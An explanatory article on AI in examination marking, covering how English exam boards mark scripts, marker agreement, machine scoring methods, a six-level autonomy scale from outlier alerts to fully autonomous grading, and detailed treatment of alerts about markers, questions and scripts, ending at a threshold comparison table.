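# Levels of autonomy in AI-assisted marking: from outlier alerts to fully autonomous grading

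## How examinations are marked, by people and by machines

An examiner marks an answer by comparing it with a mark scheme (the written rules for what earns marks, also called a rubric) and giving it a number of points, called a mark. The exam board then adds up the marks and converts the total into a grade, such as a B or a 7. Computers have done parts of this work for decades, and language models have extended what machines can attempt from one-word answers to essays and handwritten geometry. Current software ranges from tools that only flag markers whose marks look odd to systems that release marks no person has checked. The effect of adding a machine depends on the existing marking process, which exam boards built around the known weaknesses of human markers.

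### One script through a large examination

England's school examinations are a well-documented case. Students sit GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and a few exam boards set and mark the papers under a regulator, Ofqual. Ofqual counted more than 17 million scripts from the summer of 2025 (a script is one student's answers to one paper). The boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts and issued roughly 6.5 million results that summer.

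Exam boards scan the scripts, and software usually splits them into separate questions. One examiner then marks many students' answers to, say, question 4 while another marks question 5, and neither knows the students' identities or schools, according to the official guidance *What happens after you have taken your exams or assessments* (2026). Most examiners are current or former teachers. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) puts their average experience at 20 years of teaching and 10 of examining.

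Experienced examiners can still read the same mark scheme differently, so boards train them on it before they start marking, in a step called standardisation. AQA's *Quality assessment*, the board's account of its own procedure, describes a panel of senior examiners who agree marks for a set of real answers. Each examiner then marks the same answers and discusses any differences with a team leader, who decides when the examiner may start.

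Checking continues during live marking. Senior examiners pick further answers, agree a "definitive" mark for each, and mix these seeds (seed scripts, where the board uses whole papers) into the examiners' work unannounced. About one answer in twenty is typically a seed, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, Ofqual, 2018). Boards let an examiner's mark differ from the definitive mark up to a limit called the tolerance. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) gives the example of an 8-mark question with a tolerance of one. If the definitive mark is 6, then 5, 6 and 7 are all accepted. A 1-mark question would normally have no tolerance. On a 20-mark question the tolerance can be wider, and Tes, a magazine for teachers, describes a case in which 13 to 16 count as correct and 12 does not. An examiner whose mark falls outside the tolerance may have to stop marking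 that question until the team leader has looked into it. After repeated failures, the board can pass the work to someone else.

Seeds work less well for long essays, so boards often use double marking for these. Two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks, and a senior examiner decides if the marks differ by more than the tolerance. Hiding the first mark matters because, as Ofqual observes, team leaders who review marks already given are more likely to agree with them.

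Boards double-mark only a sample of answers. Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking* (Ofqual working paper, January 2026) that boards have little time for marking and do not consider a second reading of every script feasible. For most answers, the mark is therefore the judgement of one person whom the board has tested on other answers.

When marking is nearly complete, the board sets the grade boundaries, the lowest totals that earn each grade. It raises them if the paper proved easy and lowers them if it proved hard, and no grade has a quota, as Ofqual (2026) told schools in its May newsletter. Results come out in August. A school that suspects an error can pay for a clerical check of the totals or for a review of marking, in which a different examiner looks for errors in the original marking. The mark can go down as well as up. The school can then appeal formally to the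 board, and after that apply to an Ofqual service that examines whether the board followed its procedures but cannot re-mark anything, according to Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026).

Schools challenged 4.6% of the grades awarded in summer 2025, and boards changed 1.1%, or about 73,000 grades, nearly all of them upwards (official statistics, *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*, 2025). The 1.1% is not the error rate of the marking, because schools choose which grades to challenge. At GCSE they most often challenge a grade 3, one below the grade that further study and skilled jobs tend to require. AQA notes that reviewers may change a mark only where there has clearly been an error, so a harsh but defensible mark stays.

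A university course usually runs on a much smaller scale. One lecturer may set the paper, write the mark scheme and mark every answer, sometimes knowing whose it is. A colleague may look over a sample, but there are rarely any seeds. A lecturer who reads a whole script may also let an impression of the student from one answer affect how they mark the next. Ofqual's *Quality of Marking* (2014) gives this as a reason for splitting scripts by question. Splitting also allows a generous marker on one question to partly offset a harsh marker on another, which can't happen when one severe lecturer marks the whole script.

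### Three kinds of mark scheme, and how far markers agree

How much the marker has to decide depends largely on the kind of mark scheme.

- **Objective.** "Which gas do plants release during photosynthesis?" (1 mark). The scheme gives the only accepted answer, oxygen, and the marker checks for a match. The expert judgement came earlier, when somebody wrote the question and settled which spellings to accept.
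- **Points-based.** "Name two types of rock" (2 marks). The scheme lists igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, and any two of them earn a mark each. The marker has to find the creditable points in the student's own words.
- **Levels-based.** "How far does social class explain differences in achievement at school?" (25 marks). The scheme describes levels of performance, perhaps from isolated assertions up to a sustained and balanced argument, and each level covers a band of marks. The marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within the band.

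Markers tend to agree less further down this list. The more freedom a question gives, the more students write answers that nobody foresaw. A marker can match "oxygen" to the expected answer, but has to evaluate an essay using their own knowledge of the subject and experience of teaching it. Markers can also differ by far more on a 25-mark scale than on a 1-mark scale.

Raikes and Massey (2007), in *Item-level examiner agreement*, measured the drop in agreement by having three or four examiners mark the same scripts in each of five subjects. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from the students and not from the examiners. It is 1 when examiners agree perfectly and 0 when their marks look random. It averaged 0.973 on objective questions, 0.820 on points-based ones and 0.773 on levels-based ones. There were only ten levels-based questions, and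 those varied widely. Six sociology essays averaged 0.825, slightly above the points-based average, while three longer economics answers averaged 0.631. No student's result depended on this marking, so the examiners may have taken less care than usual.

Live marking gives a similar picture. Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared examiners' marks with their team leaders' marks on about 1,000 questions from 38 examinations. On half of the 1-mark questions, the two gave the same mark at least about 99% of the time. Among questions worth the same number of marks, agreement was higher on objective questions than on points-based ones, by about 3 percentage points at 1 mark and about 10 at 5 to 9 marks. Agreement was lower where students had to write more, and where the scheme listed more valid points than marks available. But among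 questions worth 10 marks or more, the levels-based ones had the higher agreement. This counts against the idea that a looser scheme always means worse marking, though Bramley treats the result with caution because those questions came from a few subjects.

Bramley points out that if his rock question were changed to "name two types of rock other than igneous", the scheme would have exactly two answers for two marks, so markers should agree more often. But it would also be a different question. It is easy to increase agreement in ways that reduce validity, the degree to which marks reflect the knowledge or skill that the assessment is meant to measure. Anyone rewriting questions so that a machine can mark them faces the same temptation.

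Rhead and colleagues estimated how this disagreement affects students' grades. They used about 16.4 million marks from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them on seeds, to measure how far examiners' marks typically differed from the definitive mark. From that they calculated the chance that a student would receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given. It was 0.96 in one mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one English language and literature qualification. The chance of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 in every qualification.

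The 0.52 is less bad than it sounds, but it is still a concern. The measure treats only one mark as right even where another would be defensible, and it gives lower results for papers whose grade boundaries are close together. The data are also nine years old. Sherwood's *Exam marking consistency: Ofqual must publish data* reports that Ofqual has published figures for each subject only once. Still, those figures are enough to show that "as accurate as a human marker" means very little unless the subject is specified.

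Whole qualifications were more consistent than the single papers within them because errors partly cancel when more marks are added together. If markers' errors on different questions are independent, their variances add, so the typical error in a total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. If the typical error is one mark on each of 25 questions, the typical error in the total is about 5 marks, not 25. Rhead and colleagues assume this independence, which is plausible when scripts are split among many examiners but much less so when one marker, human or machine, handles every question.

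### Five ways a machine produces a mark

Automated essay scoring began in 1966 with Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, whose scores correlated with those of human markers at 0.71 to 0.78. The American testing organisation ETS has used its e-rater system since 1999, and neural networks outperformed such systems on a standard benchmark in 2016, as *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recounts. General-purpose language models are the newest method, but the older ones remain in use.

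Williamson sorts the methods into five types. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as giving one mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" and none to everyone else. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether to accept "oxigen" or the chemical symbol. The method suits closed questions, because a good answer gets no credit if the rule's author didn't anticipate it.

A second method uses features of the text that designers choose and a computer can measure. Page's system used essay length and word frequency, according to *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025); a modern system may use more than a thousand features. The designers then fit a statistical model that uses these features to predict the marks human examiners gave to a set of training answers. Including length may bring the machine's marks closer to the examiners', but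 questions are not usually meant to test the ability to write at length.

A neural network trained on marked answers derives its own features from the text instead of using features chosen by people. Many of the derived features mean nothing to a human reader. The network learns expert judgement only from the examiners' marks, along with any biases those marks contain.

Builders can also fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a very large body of text and training it further on marked answers. They control the marked answers but not the original text, which can introduce its own biases.

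Finally, a general language model can work without any marked answers. It receives the mark scheme, the student's answer and perhaps a few examples. This is appealing for examinations like England's, where there are few marked answers to train on because boards write new questions for every session and almost never try them out first. Williamson warns that putting a mark scheme in the prompt does not build the scheme into the model. Whether the model applies it has to be tested.

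| Method | Where human judgement enters | Same answer, same mark? | Can anyone explain the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | In the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Model built on chosen features | In the choice of features and the marked training answers | Yes | Yes, for an expert |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | Only in the marked training answers | Yes | No |
| Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | In the marked answers used for fine-tuning | Not always | No |
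| General language model given the mark scheme | In the mark scheme and the prompt | Not always | No |

The last "No" holds even though a language model can justify a mark in fluent prose. Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning a model reports may not be the process that produced its answer. A justification may help a student or a checker, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached the mark. Williamson also holds that no current system exercises academic judgement, and Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker.

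Most scripts in English examinations are handwritten, which complicates machine marking. A language model that transcribes them may "correct" a misspelling or substitute a more likely word, and the student then gains or loses credit for something they did not write.

The "Not always" entries have a technical cause. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that even at a temperature of zero, the output can vary when the model runs on a provider's servers, because of how the servers batch requests and route them through different parts of the model.

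A model can give the same script meaningfully different marks each time it runs. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 geometry scripts four times. Between any two runs, a script's totals out of 40 were identical in 67.5% of comparisons and more than one mark apart in 22.8%. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used a stricter measure, counting how many of 23 students got an identical total for their programming homework in all five runs. The figure was 65.2% with OpenAI's gpt-4.1 but only 13.0% with the newer gpt-5, probably because gpt-5 did not permit a low temperature setting.

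Having a model mark each answer several times and taking the average or majority mark helps only to a limited extent. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated calls to the same model mostly agreed whether the mark was right or wrong, so a vote could correct little. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a test of a dozen models on essays, each model had its own bias, and averaging its marks made them more precise but did not remove the bias.

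Some human markers are also severe and others lenient, but there are thousands of them, and their errors partly cancel. The errors of a single model marking every script don't cancel in this way. If the model were equally harsh on everybody, it would do little damage, because boards set grade boundaries after marking and could lower them to match. Harshness towards only some kinds of answer is more serious, because moving the boundaries can't correct it.

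## Six levels of autonomy and how to place a system on them

Whether a machine's errors reach students depends on what people do with its output before marks are released. A model that marks unusual answers too harshly can do a lot of damage if its marks go straight onto transcripts, but does little if it only flags scripts for a senior examiner. The six levels below therefore sort systems by who produces the mark and who reads the answer before release, regardless of whether the technology is a fixed rule or the newest language model.

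| Level | What the machine does | What people do before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that bears on marks | Mark every answer |
| 1 | Raises alerts about markers, questions or scripts that look unusual | Mark every answer and decide what to do about each alert |
| 2 | Drafts feedback | Mark every answer and edit the feedback |
| 3 | Suggests a mark for every answer | Read each answer, then confirm or change the suggested mark |
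| 4 | Marks the answers and picks out the doubtful ones | Read and mark the doubtful ones |
| 5 | Marks every answer | Read none of them, or check only a sample or the statistics |

The steps to levels 3 and 4 matter most. At level 3, marking first includes a machine-generated score, usually shown to the person who decides the mark. Level 4 is the first level at which some students receive a mark for an answer that nobody has read.

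A higher level means more autonomy but not always more risk. Releasing machine marks without human review is fairly safe when the only acceptable answer is "oxygen". Having a tired lecturer confirm suggested marks on long essays could easily be riskier.

### Where the published schemes agree and disagree

The six-level scale combines several published schemes, none of which covers every level. The simplest is the University of Zurich's *Grading Framework*, which has three approaches. In Assisted Grading, software helps the grader but doesn't directly influence the points. In Semiautomated Grading, it may suggest points, and graders "retain the ability to verify and modify" them. In Automated Grading, the software does all the marking, while people verify samples and calibrate the grading curve.

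The middle approach in the University of Zurich's *AI-assisted Assessment Lifecycle* is looser than level 3. Its wording covers a grader who could check the suggestions but never does, whereas level 3 requires a person to read each answer and confirm each mark. The document also groups outlier analysis, generated feedback and human-verified preliminary scoring under one broad category, help with grading. The ladder puts these at levels 1, 2 and 3 because they go wrong in different ways. A false alert wastes a few minutes of a senior examiner's time, while a wrong suggested mark can end up on a student's record.

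Test publishers needed finer distinctions at the automated end. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* (2022), from the International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP), list five approaches:

- full automation, where nobody reviews the machine's scores
- full automation, where people review some of the scores
- partial automation, where people score the responses that the machine passes on
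- combined scoring, where a machine and a person each score every response
- human scoring throughout

ATP updated the guidelines in July 2025, mainly on generative AI, privacy and regulation. Williamson cites the same five approaches from the 2025 edition. The list doesn't include alerts, drafted feedback or level 3, where a machine marks everything and a person reviews everything. Williamson adds that last case and calls it "admittedly expensive", since it saves little or no marking time.

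A third scheme comes from researchers at the testing organisation ETS. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, also describe five routes. (This is David Williamson; Joanna Williamson wrote the Ofqual working paper.) Fully human marking and a machine as sole marker are the two extremes. The other three all use one mark from a person and one from a machine:

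- The machine's mark serves only as quality control, and a large difference sends the answer to a second person.
- The two marks count equally, as an average or a sum.
- A formula treats the person's mark as one more input, gives it a weight and combines it with the machine's mark.

This emphasis on combined marks makes sense because *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* offers guidelines for machine scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests.

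All three middle routes fall under the guidelines' single "combined" approach, but they don't all belong at the same level. If the machine's mark can only trigger a second reading, it works as an alert, and the system is at level 1. With averaging, if an examiner gives 10 and the machine gives 14, the student gets 12, a mark that neither gave and nobody has confirmed. Level 3 is the closest fit, because a person reads every answer and the machine's mark counts towards the result. The fit is awkward, though, because in parallel marking, where the examiner and the machine mark without access to each other's marks, the examiner can't be swayed by the machine's mark but can't correct it either.

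*A five level model for the adoption of machine marking* (2017), from the marking software supplier RM Results, sets out an older scale that also runs from 0 to 5. Its lower levels go from human-only marking, through better operations and on-screen aids, to "tentative marking", in which a person must validate whatever the machine suggests. At level 4 the machine has learned from human-marked answers, and at level 5 it needs only the mark scheme.

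That order may have seemed natural in 2017, when marking from the scheme alone looked like the most advanced thing a machine could do. Today a teacher can paste a mark scheme into a general language model and then check every mark it proposes. The model has the skill described on RM Results' top rung but the role described on rung 3. Conversely, an old scoring engine trained on marked essays can release marks that nobody checks.

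| Level | University of Zurich | *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* | Williamson and colleagues | RM Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No category | Fully human | Fully human | Human-only marking |
| 1 | Assisted | Combined, if the machine's score only triggers a review | Quality control of human marking | Process improvements (roughly) |
| 2 | Assisted | No category | No category | Augmented marking (roughly) |
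| 3 | Semiautomated | Combined, if the machine's score counts | Averaged or weighted marks | Tentative marking |
| 4 | No category | Partially automated | No category | No category |
| 5 | Automated | Fully automated, with or without some review | Machine as sole marker | Both kinds of auto-marking |

The schemes also differ over how much checking counts as human review. The guidelines separate automated scoring with some review from automated scoring with none, while Zurich treats sample checks as an ordinary part of automated grading. Williamson asks, but does not answer, whether experts who only monitor the statistics of machine-marked questions are reviewing the marking. The ladder puts all of these at level 5. Checking 200 answers out of 10,000 may reveal a good deal about the marking, but no person has read the other 9,800.

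### Four questions for placing a system

The same product can be at different levels, depending on how the buyer sets it up. Slides from RM (2025) list several settings for one marking engine. With AI marking only, the engine is at level 5. It is still at level 5 if people also mark a fixed percentage of the answers, since that is only a sample. If people double-mark the work near grade boundaries, it is at level 4, with closeness to a boundary used in place of doubt about the mark. If people review every AI mark, it is at level 3.

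Being told that there is a "human in the loop" doesn't help much either. Williamson argues that such phrases mean little until somebody specifies what the human does. The UK government's term "automated decision-making" covers both decisions made without human judgement and decisions in which a machine only assists. Asking four questions in order is more useful.

1. Who produces the first mark? If a person does, and the machine's output can never become part of the mark, the system is at level 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the machine contributes nothing, alerts or draft feedback. If the machine's mark can count, the system is at level 3 or above.
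2. Who reads the answer before release? If someone reads every answer, the system is at level 3. If people read only the answers that a rule or the machine has singled out as doubtful, it is at level 4. If they read none, or a sample, it is at level 5. Reading means reading the student's own words. Someone who looks only at the machine's justification has not read the answer.
3. What happens if the person does nothing? At level 3 the mark should wait. If unconfirmed marks go out when a deadline passes, the system is at level 5 for every answer the person didn't reach. A doubtful answer at level 4 should likewise stay in the queue and not receive the machine's mark by default.
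4. Who can change the result? The reader needs the authority and the time to overrule the machine. If a lecturer has to apply to a committee for every change, the suggested mark is close to final before anyone has read the answer. The question can also expose a false level 1. Software that automatically raises the marks of an examiner it classes as severe is doing more than raising alerts, because it is changing marks.

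The first two answers give the level on paper. The last two can push it up.

The questions should be asked separately about each type of item in an exam. According to the guidelines, an organisation can choose its approach item by item, since a scoring system may do well on some items and badly on others. A science paper could reasonably have its one-word answers at level 5 and its long explanations at level 1. An examiner and a machine can also split the marking of one answer, with the machine marking spelling, for example, and the examiner marking the argument. Each part then has its own level, and somebody has to make sure the student doesn't get credit twice for the same thing.

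### When a person confirms everything

The third and fourth questions draw on an argument about legal responsibility by Tjong Tjin Tai (2022), in *Liability for AI Decision-Making*. As Williamson reports it, an AI system acts as the decision-maker if and only if its decision takes effect automatically. Having a person in between doesn't necessarily change this. An employee who passes on every output without challenging it, perhaps on the employer's instructions, is only part of the mechanism that puts the machine's decision into effect.

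Suppose a lecturer sees a suggested mark of 12 and clicks "confirm" without reading the essay. If the machine had suggested 9, the lecturer would have confirmed that instead. The result depended entirely on the machine, so the machine made the decision, even though the record has a person's name on it. A system described as level 3 can therefore operate at level 5. There is some reason to expect this, because people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of the work is correct and the process lets them approve it without thinking.

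It is hard to tell whether it has happened, because a careful person who checks a good machine will also confirm nearly everything. If 3% of suggested marks are wrong and the checker catches every one, 97% of the marks still go through unchanged. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The time spent on each answer is better evidence. A still better test would be to plant some wrong suggestions, much as exam boards plant seeds, and count how many the checker corrects.

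The line is also less sharp in practice than the argument suggests. The same lecturer may read every essay on Monday and click through the last fifty on Friday. Asking what share of the machine's mistakes a checker catches is probably more useful than asking whether the checker "really" decides.

Two invented systems show how much a system's label can differ from its actual level. In the first, a university has 10,000 essays of about 500 words each. A tool suggests a mark for every essay, and the supplier describes the process as "lecturer-confirmed". Lecturers can change any mark, but unconfirmed marks go out automatically at noon on Friday. The university has paid for 100 hours of checking. At 250 words a minute, reading an essay takes two minutes, so staff can read at most 3,000 essays, with no time left to consider the marks. The system is therefore at level 5 for at least 7,000 essays.

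In the second, an exam board's software marks every answer, but the system is at level 1 because the software's mark can't become part of any student's result. An examiner also marks every answer without seeing the software's mark, and the examiner's mark stands unless the two differ by more than the tolerance. If they do, a senior examiner reads the answer and sets the mark, and the board releases nothing until this is done. The software still has some influence, since no senior examiner reviews an answer that it and the examiner both mark wrongly in the same way. If the board started averaging the two marks to save on senior examiners, the system would move to level 3 without any change to the software.

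### A sum for comparing the levels

As Williamson points out, the risk of a wrong output is different from the risk that the output takes effect, because there may be checks in between. A simple sum keeps the two apart:

wrong marks left standing = N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

N is the number of answers, and e is the error rate, the share of first marks that are wrong. Of those wrong marks, c is the share that someone corrects before release, and r is the share of the remaining ones corrected on appeal.

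The running example is a cohort of 10,000 answers. The baseline assumption is that people marking without a machine get 3% of the marks wrong, which makes 300 wrong marks before any check or appeal. All figures for this cohort are hypothetical and show how the parts of the calculation interact. On an essay, "wrong" has to mean something like "outside the tolerance". The definition must be the same for people and machines, or the comparison is worthless.

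Suppose a machine gives the wrong mark to 500 answers, or 5% of the total. If checkers catch 40% of these errors, 300 wrong marks go out, the same as the baseline. If appeals then correct 5% of those, 285 remain. But if the checkers are mostly clicking "confirm" and catch only 10%, 450 wrong marks go out and about 428 remain after appeals.

More generally, if appeals work equally well in both cases, a machine with error rate e matches the unchecked human baseline when c = 1 − 0.03/e. At an error rate of 5%, checkers need to catch 40% of the errors. At 10% they need to catch 70%, which is hard when nine marks out of ten are right. A machine with an error rate of 2% would leave only 200 wrong marks even with no checking. Whether people or machines leave fewer wrong marks therefore depends on e and c, which somebody has to measure.

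Different levels change different terms. Level 1 alerts are meant to raise c but don't change e, because people still give the marks. At level 3, e becomes the machine's error rate, and c depends on the attention of the person who confirms the mark. Level 4 needs separate calculations for the answers the machine marks itself and those it passes on, because both the markers and the difficulty of the answers differ. At level 5, c is close to zero unless a sample leads to a wider re-mark, so the result depends almost entirely on e and r.

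The sum leaves out several things, including the errors checkers can introduce by changing marks that were right. If the machine marks 9,500 answers correctly and checkers wrongly alter 1% of those marks, that adds 95 wrong marks.

The sum also leaves out the size of the errors. Three hundred marks that are each wrong by 1 point misplace 300 points, while sixty marks that are each wrong by 8 misplace 480. The second case still looks five times better because the sum counts only how many marks are wrong. The direction of the errors matters too, particularly for appeals, because few students complain about a mark that is too high. If half the errors are generous and nobody appeals against those, r can't exceed 0.5, however good the appeals process is.

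The stakes of the assessment also matter. A wrong mark on a practice quiz may lead a student to spend ten minutes revising the wrong material, while one in a final examination may lose them a university place, though only if it moves their total across a grade boundary.

Finally, the sum gives the same 300 whether the errors are scattered or shared. Scattered errors fall on students roughly at random and partly cancel over a whole qualification. Shared errors have a common cause, such as a machine that might reject a valid method taught at one school and mark down every student who uses it. Williamson cites Newton's argument that the public tolerates random error in exams better than bias, because people accept exams largely as an alternative to favouritism and random error favours nobody.

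One advantage of shared errors is that finding one can reveal the rest. But someone has to find the cause before a re-mark can be limited to the students affected. Williamson notes that without a satisfactory explanation, the organisation may have to re-mark every answer by hand. Even a limited re-mark makes the marking less fair unless the question has one objectively correct answer, because people will in practice judge the re-marked answers by slightly different criteria from those the machine applied to the rest.

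## Level 1: alerts about unusual markers, questions and scripts

At level 1 people mark every answer, and software looks for marks that may be wrong. Exam boards have for years used seeds, which are answers with marks already agreed, to find examiners who need attention, and this takes only simple arithmetic. Language models add a second mark for every answer, including the large majority that no second examiner reads.

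At Level 1, software issues an alert when a marker, question or script departs from the expected pattern, but it does not change any marks. A severe examiner, a faulty mark scheme and a single careless mark show up differently in the data, so the software needs a different method to find each.

### Markers

According to research cited in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass/fail outcomes in the clinical examinations for MRCP, a British qualification for doctors.

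For each seed, the software compares the examiner's mark with the definitive mark. The simplest alert goes off when the two differ by more than the tolerance. Only the definitive mark counts towards the student's result, as Rhead and colleagues explain, so an examiner's error on a seed does not affect it.

Checking each seed against a tolerance misses small errors that always go the same way. On an 8-mark question with a tolerance of one, an examiner who gives 5 to every answer worth 6 will pass every seed, while every student with such an answer loses a mark. The software should therefore also calculate a severity score from the average difference between the examiner's marks and the seeds' agreed marks.

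Suppose an examiner has marked 20 seeds on this question, averaging 0.6 marks below the definitive marks. Among examiners generally, these differences have a standard deviation of 0.9 marks. The average of 20 such differences has a standard error of 0.9/√20, or about 0.2 marks, which gives a severity score of 0.6/0.2 = 3. A fair examiner would score 3 or more, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. After only 5 seeds, the same average difference would give a score of 1.5, which a fair examiner would reach about one time in seven.

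The drawback of waiting for more seeds is that the examiner keeps marking real answers in the meantime. If one answer in twenty is a seed, they have marked 380 real answers by the time they reach the twentieth seed.

The software should also check the spread of an examiner's differences, because an examiner who is two marks too generous on half the seeds and two marks too harsh on the other half has an average difference of zero. It should look at changes over time too. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* cites studies in which severity drifted during long marking sessions, and in which average scripts got higher marks after weak scripts and lower marks after strong ones.

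Without seeds, the software has only ordinary marks to work with. An examiner whose students average 3 out of 8 may be severe, but may also have had weak students or hard questions. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that estimates all three influences together. For a 1-mark question it is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − severity

P is the probability that the student gets the mark. For a student of ability 1 answering a question of difficulty 0, P is 0.73 with a marker of severity 0, 0.62 with a harsh marker (0.5) and 0.82 with a lenient one (−0.5). For questions worth more marks, the model applies a similar equation to each step from one mark to the next.

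The model can only separate these influences if markers overlap. In the exam described in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a single teaching assistant marked all the answers to each problem part. This treats students alike on each part, but if the marks are low, nobody can tell from the marks alone whether the question was hard or the marker was harsh. Having several assistants mark some of the same answers would solve this.

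Markers who have marked very little are also hard to judge. *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for comparing human and AI graders, uses partial pooling, which moves each grader's estimated severity towards the average for similar graders. The fewer answers someone has marked, the further their estimate moves. If examiners' true severities have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25 marks, the 0.6 in the example shrinks to about 0.36 after 20 seeds and to 0.17 after 5. This reduces the number of alerts about new examiners that are due to chance, but it also takes longer to detect new examiners who really are severe.

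### Questions

A sudden change in the average mark is the easiest sign to see. If an 8-mark question averages 5.1 for three days and then drops to 4.2, the cause may be harmless, such as a batch of scripts from weaker schools. But a scanning fault may have cut off the second page, or a team leader may have told examiners to be stricter.

Mark schemes sometimes change during marking. In a machine-learning exam studied in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), instructors emailed two corrections affecting the same question while grading was under way. Unless someone re-marks the answers graded before a correction, those answers are marked under a different scheme from the rest.

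Changes between years are harder to interpret, because a lower pass rate can mean weaker answers or stricter marking. Scotland's pass rate in Higher history, an exam usually taken at about 17, dropped in 2024, and much of the controversy concerned the paper on Scottish history. The Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) moved that paper to on-screen marking the next year. According to Tes' *SQA exploring use of AI to analyse exam marker feedback* (2025), the SQA said this would let it deal with problems in the mark scheme in real time.

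Another sign is poor discrimination, meaning that students who do well on the rest of the paper do no better on this question than weaker students. The usual measure is the correlation between marks on the question and marks on the rest of the paper. A negative correlation on a multiple-choice question often means that the answer key is wrong, since the strongest students then lose the mark. A correlation near zero may only mean that almost everyone got the question right.

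Disagreement may also be concentrated in one question. Suppose pairs of marks differ by more than the tolerance on 2% of answers to most questions but on 15% of answers to question 7. The mark scheme for question 7 is a likelier cause than individual examiners, so retraining them one at a time would probably waste effort. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) applied this idea to a checklist for judging research studies, and revising the checklist in light of disagreements between people and models improved agreement. Exam boards could do the same with a mark scheme, ideally after a trial on the first hundred answers or so, though narrowing the scheme can also raise agreement while making the marks less valid.

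### Scripts

To find individual wrong marks, the software needs a second mark for each answer. In parallel marking, a machine supplies that mark, and a large gap between the two triggers an alert. Williamson notes that keeping the marks separate avoids anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen influences their judgement. Parallel marking can also speed up alerts about markers, because 20 comparisons take 20 answers instead of 400. However, each comparison is weaker evidence than a seed, because nobody has agreed that the machine's mark is right.

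The software should first correct for any general tendency of the model to mark too high or too low. One model in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* gave about 10 points too many on a scale of about 65. Without a correction, a soundly marked script would show a 10-point gap between the examiner's and model's marks, while a script that the examiner had also marked 10 points too high would show no gap. Subtracting the model's average error, measured on answers with agreed marks, fixes this, but doesn't help if the model marks too low only on certain kinds of answer.

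*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of mathematical solutions 87% of the time, while the graduates and a language model agreed only 67% of the time. When two assistants disagreed, often one of them had missed an error, the kind of mistake an alert should catch. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistant did. It also required more explicit reasoning and sometimes gave lower marks to solutions that differed from the instructor's. Disagreements like these would produce many false alerts.

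No More Marking, whose software has people and AI judge which of two pieces of writing is better, reports more encouraging results. Its AI agrees with the human judge about 80–85% of the time, and most disagreements are small. Larger ones that need explaining make up about 0.5–1% of all judgements, and the company attributes most of those to human error. These are a supplier's figures for a different task, but they support concentrating on large disagreements.

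These alerts leave small errors uncorrected. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* tested whether disagreement among several models could show which answers needed a human marker. For plots that students had made with code, choosing answers this way worked no better than choosing at random, because the remaining errors were small and didn't coincide with the models' disagreements.

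### Choosing the threshold

An alert for every difference between the AI's mark and the examiner's would be useless on most written answers. Tes (2024) reports that in research by the exam board AQA, AI marks matched senior examiners' marks on 80% of shorter biology answers and 65% of 6-mark answers. For 10,000 six-mark answers, that would mean about 3,500 alerts even if senior examiners had marked every one.

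Ordinary disagreement between human graders is a better starting point for setting the threshold. In the machine-learning exam, they typically differed by about 5 points on the 65-point scale. If such differences follow a bell curve, about 12% of them exceed 10 points and about 2% exceed 15, so a threshold of 5 would flag a lot of normal marking. The threshold should also vary by subject, because examiners differ much more on English essays than on mathematics.

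The next step is to try several thresholds on answers with agreed marks, and count the errors each one catches and the sound marks it wrongly flags. This takes a larger sample than people might expect, because if 3% of marks are wrong, 1,000 answers contain only about 30 errors. If a threshold catches 21 of them, its measured success rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be from about 50% to 85%.

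In the running example, people mark 10,000 answers and get 300 wrong. Suppose alerts flag 70% of the wrong marks and 5% of the correct ones. That produces 210 true alerts (70% of 300) and 485 false ones (5% of 9,700), so only about 30% of alerts are right. If reviewers correct every wrong mark that is flagged, 90 errors remain.

Most alerts are false even though the software correctly leaves 95% of sound marks unflagged, because there are 32 times as many sound marks as wrong ones. The more accurate the marking, the larger the share of alerts that are false. If the cohort had 1,000 wrong marks, the same software would raise 700 true alerts and 450 false ones, so 61% would be right.

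The table compares this threshold with two others, using invented rates.

| Threshold | Wrong marks caught | Sound marks flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 150 | 97 | 61% | 150 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 210 | 485 | 30% | 90 |
| Low | 85% | 15% | 255 | 1,455 | 15% | 45 |

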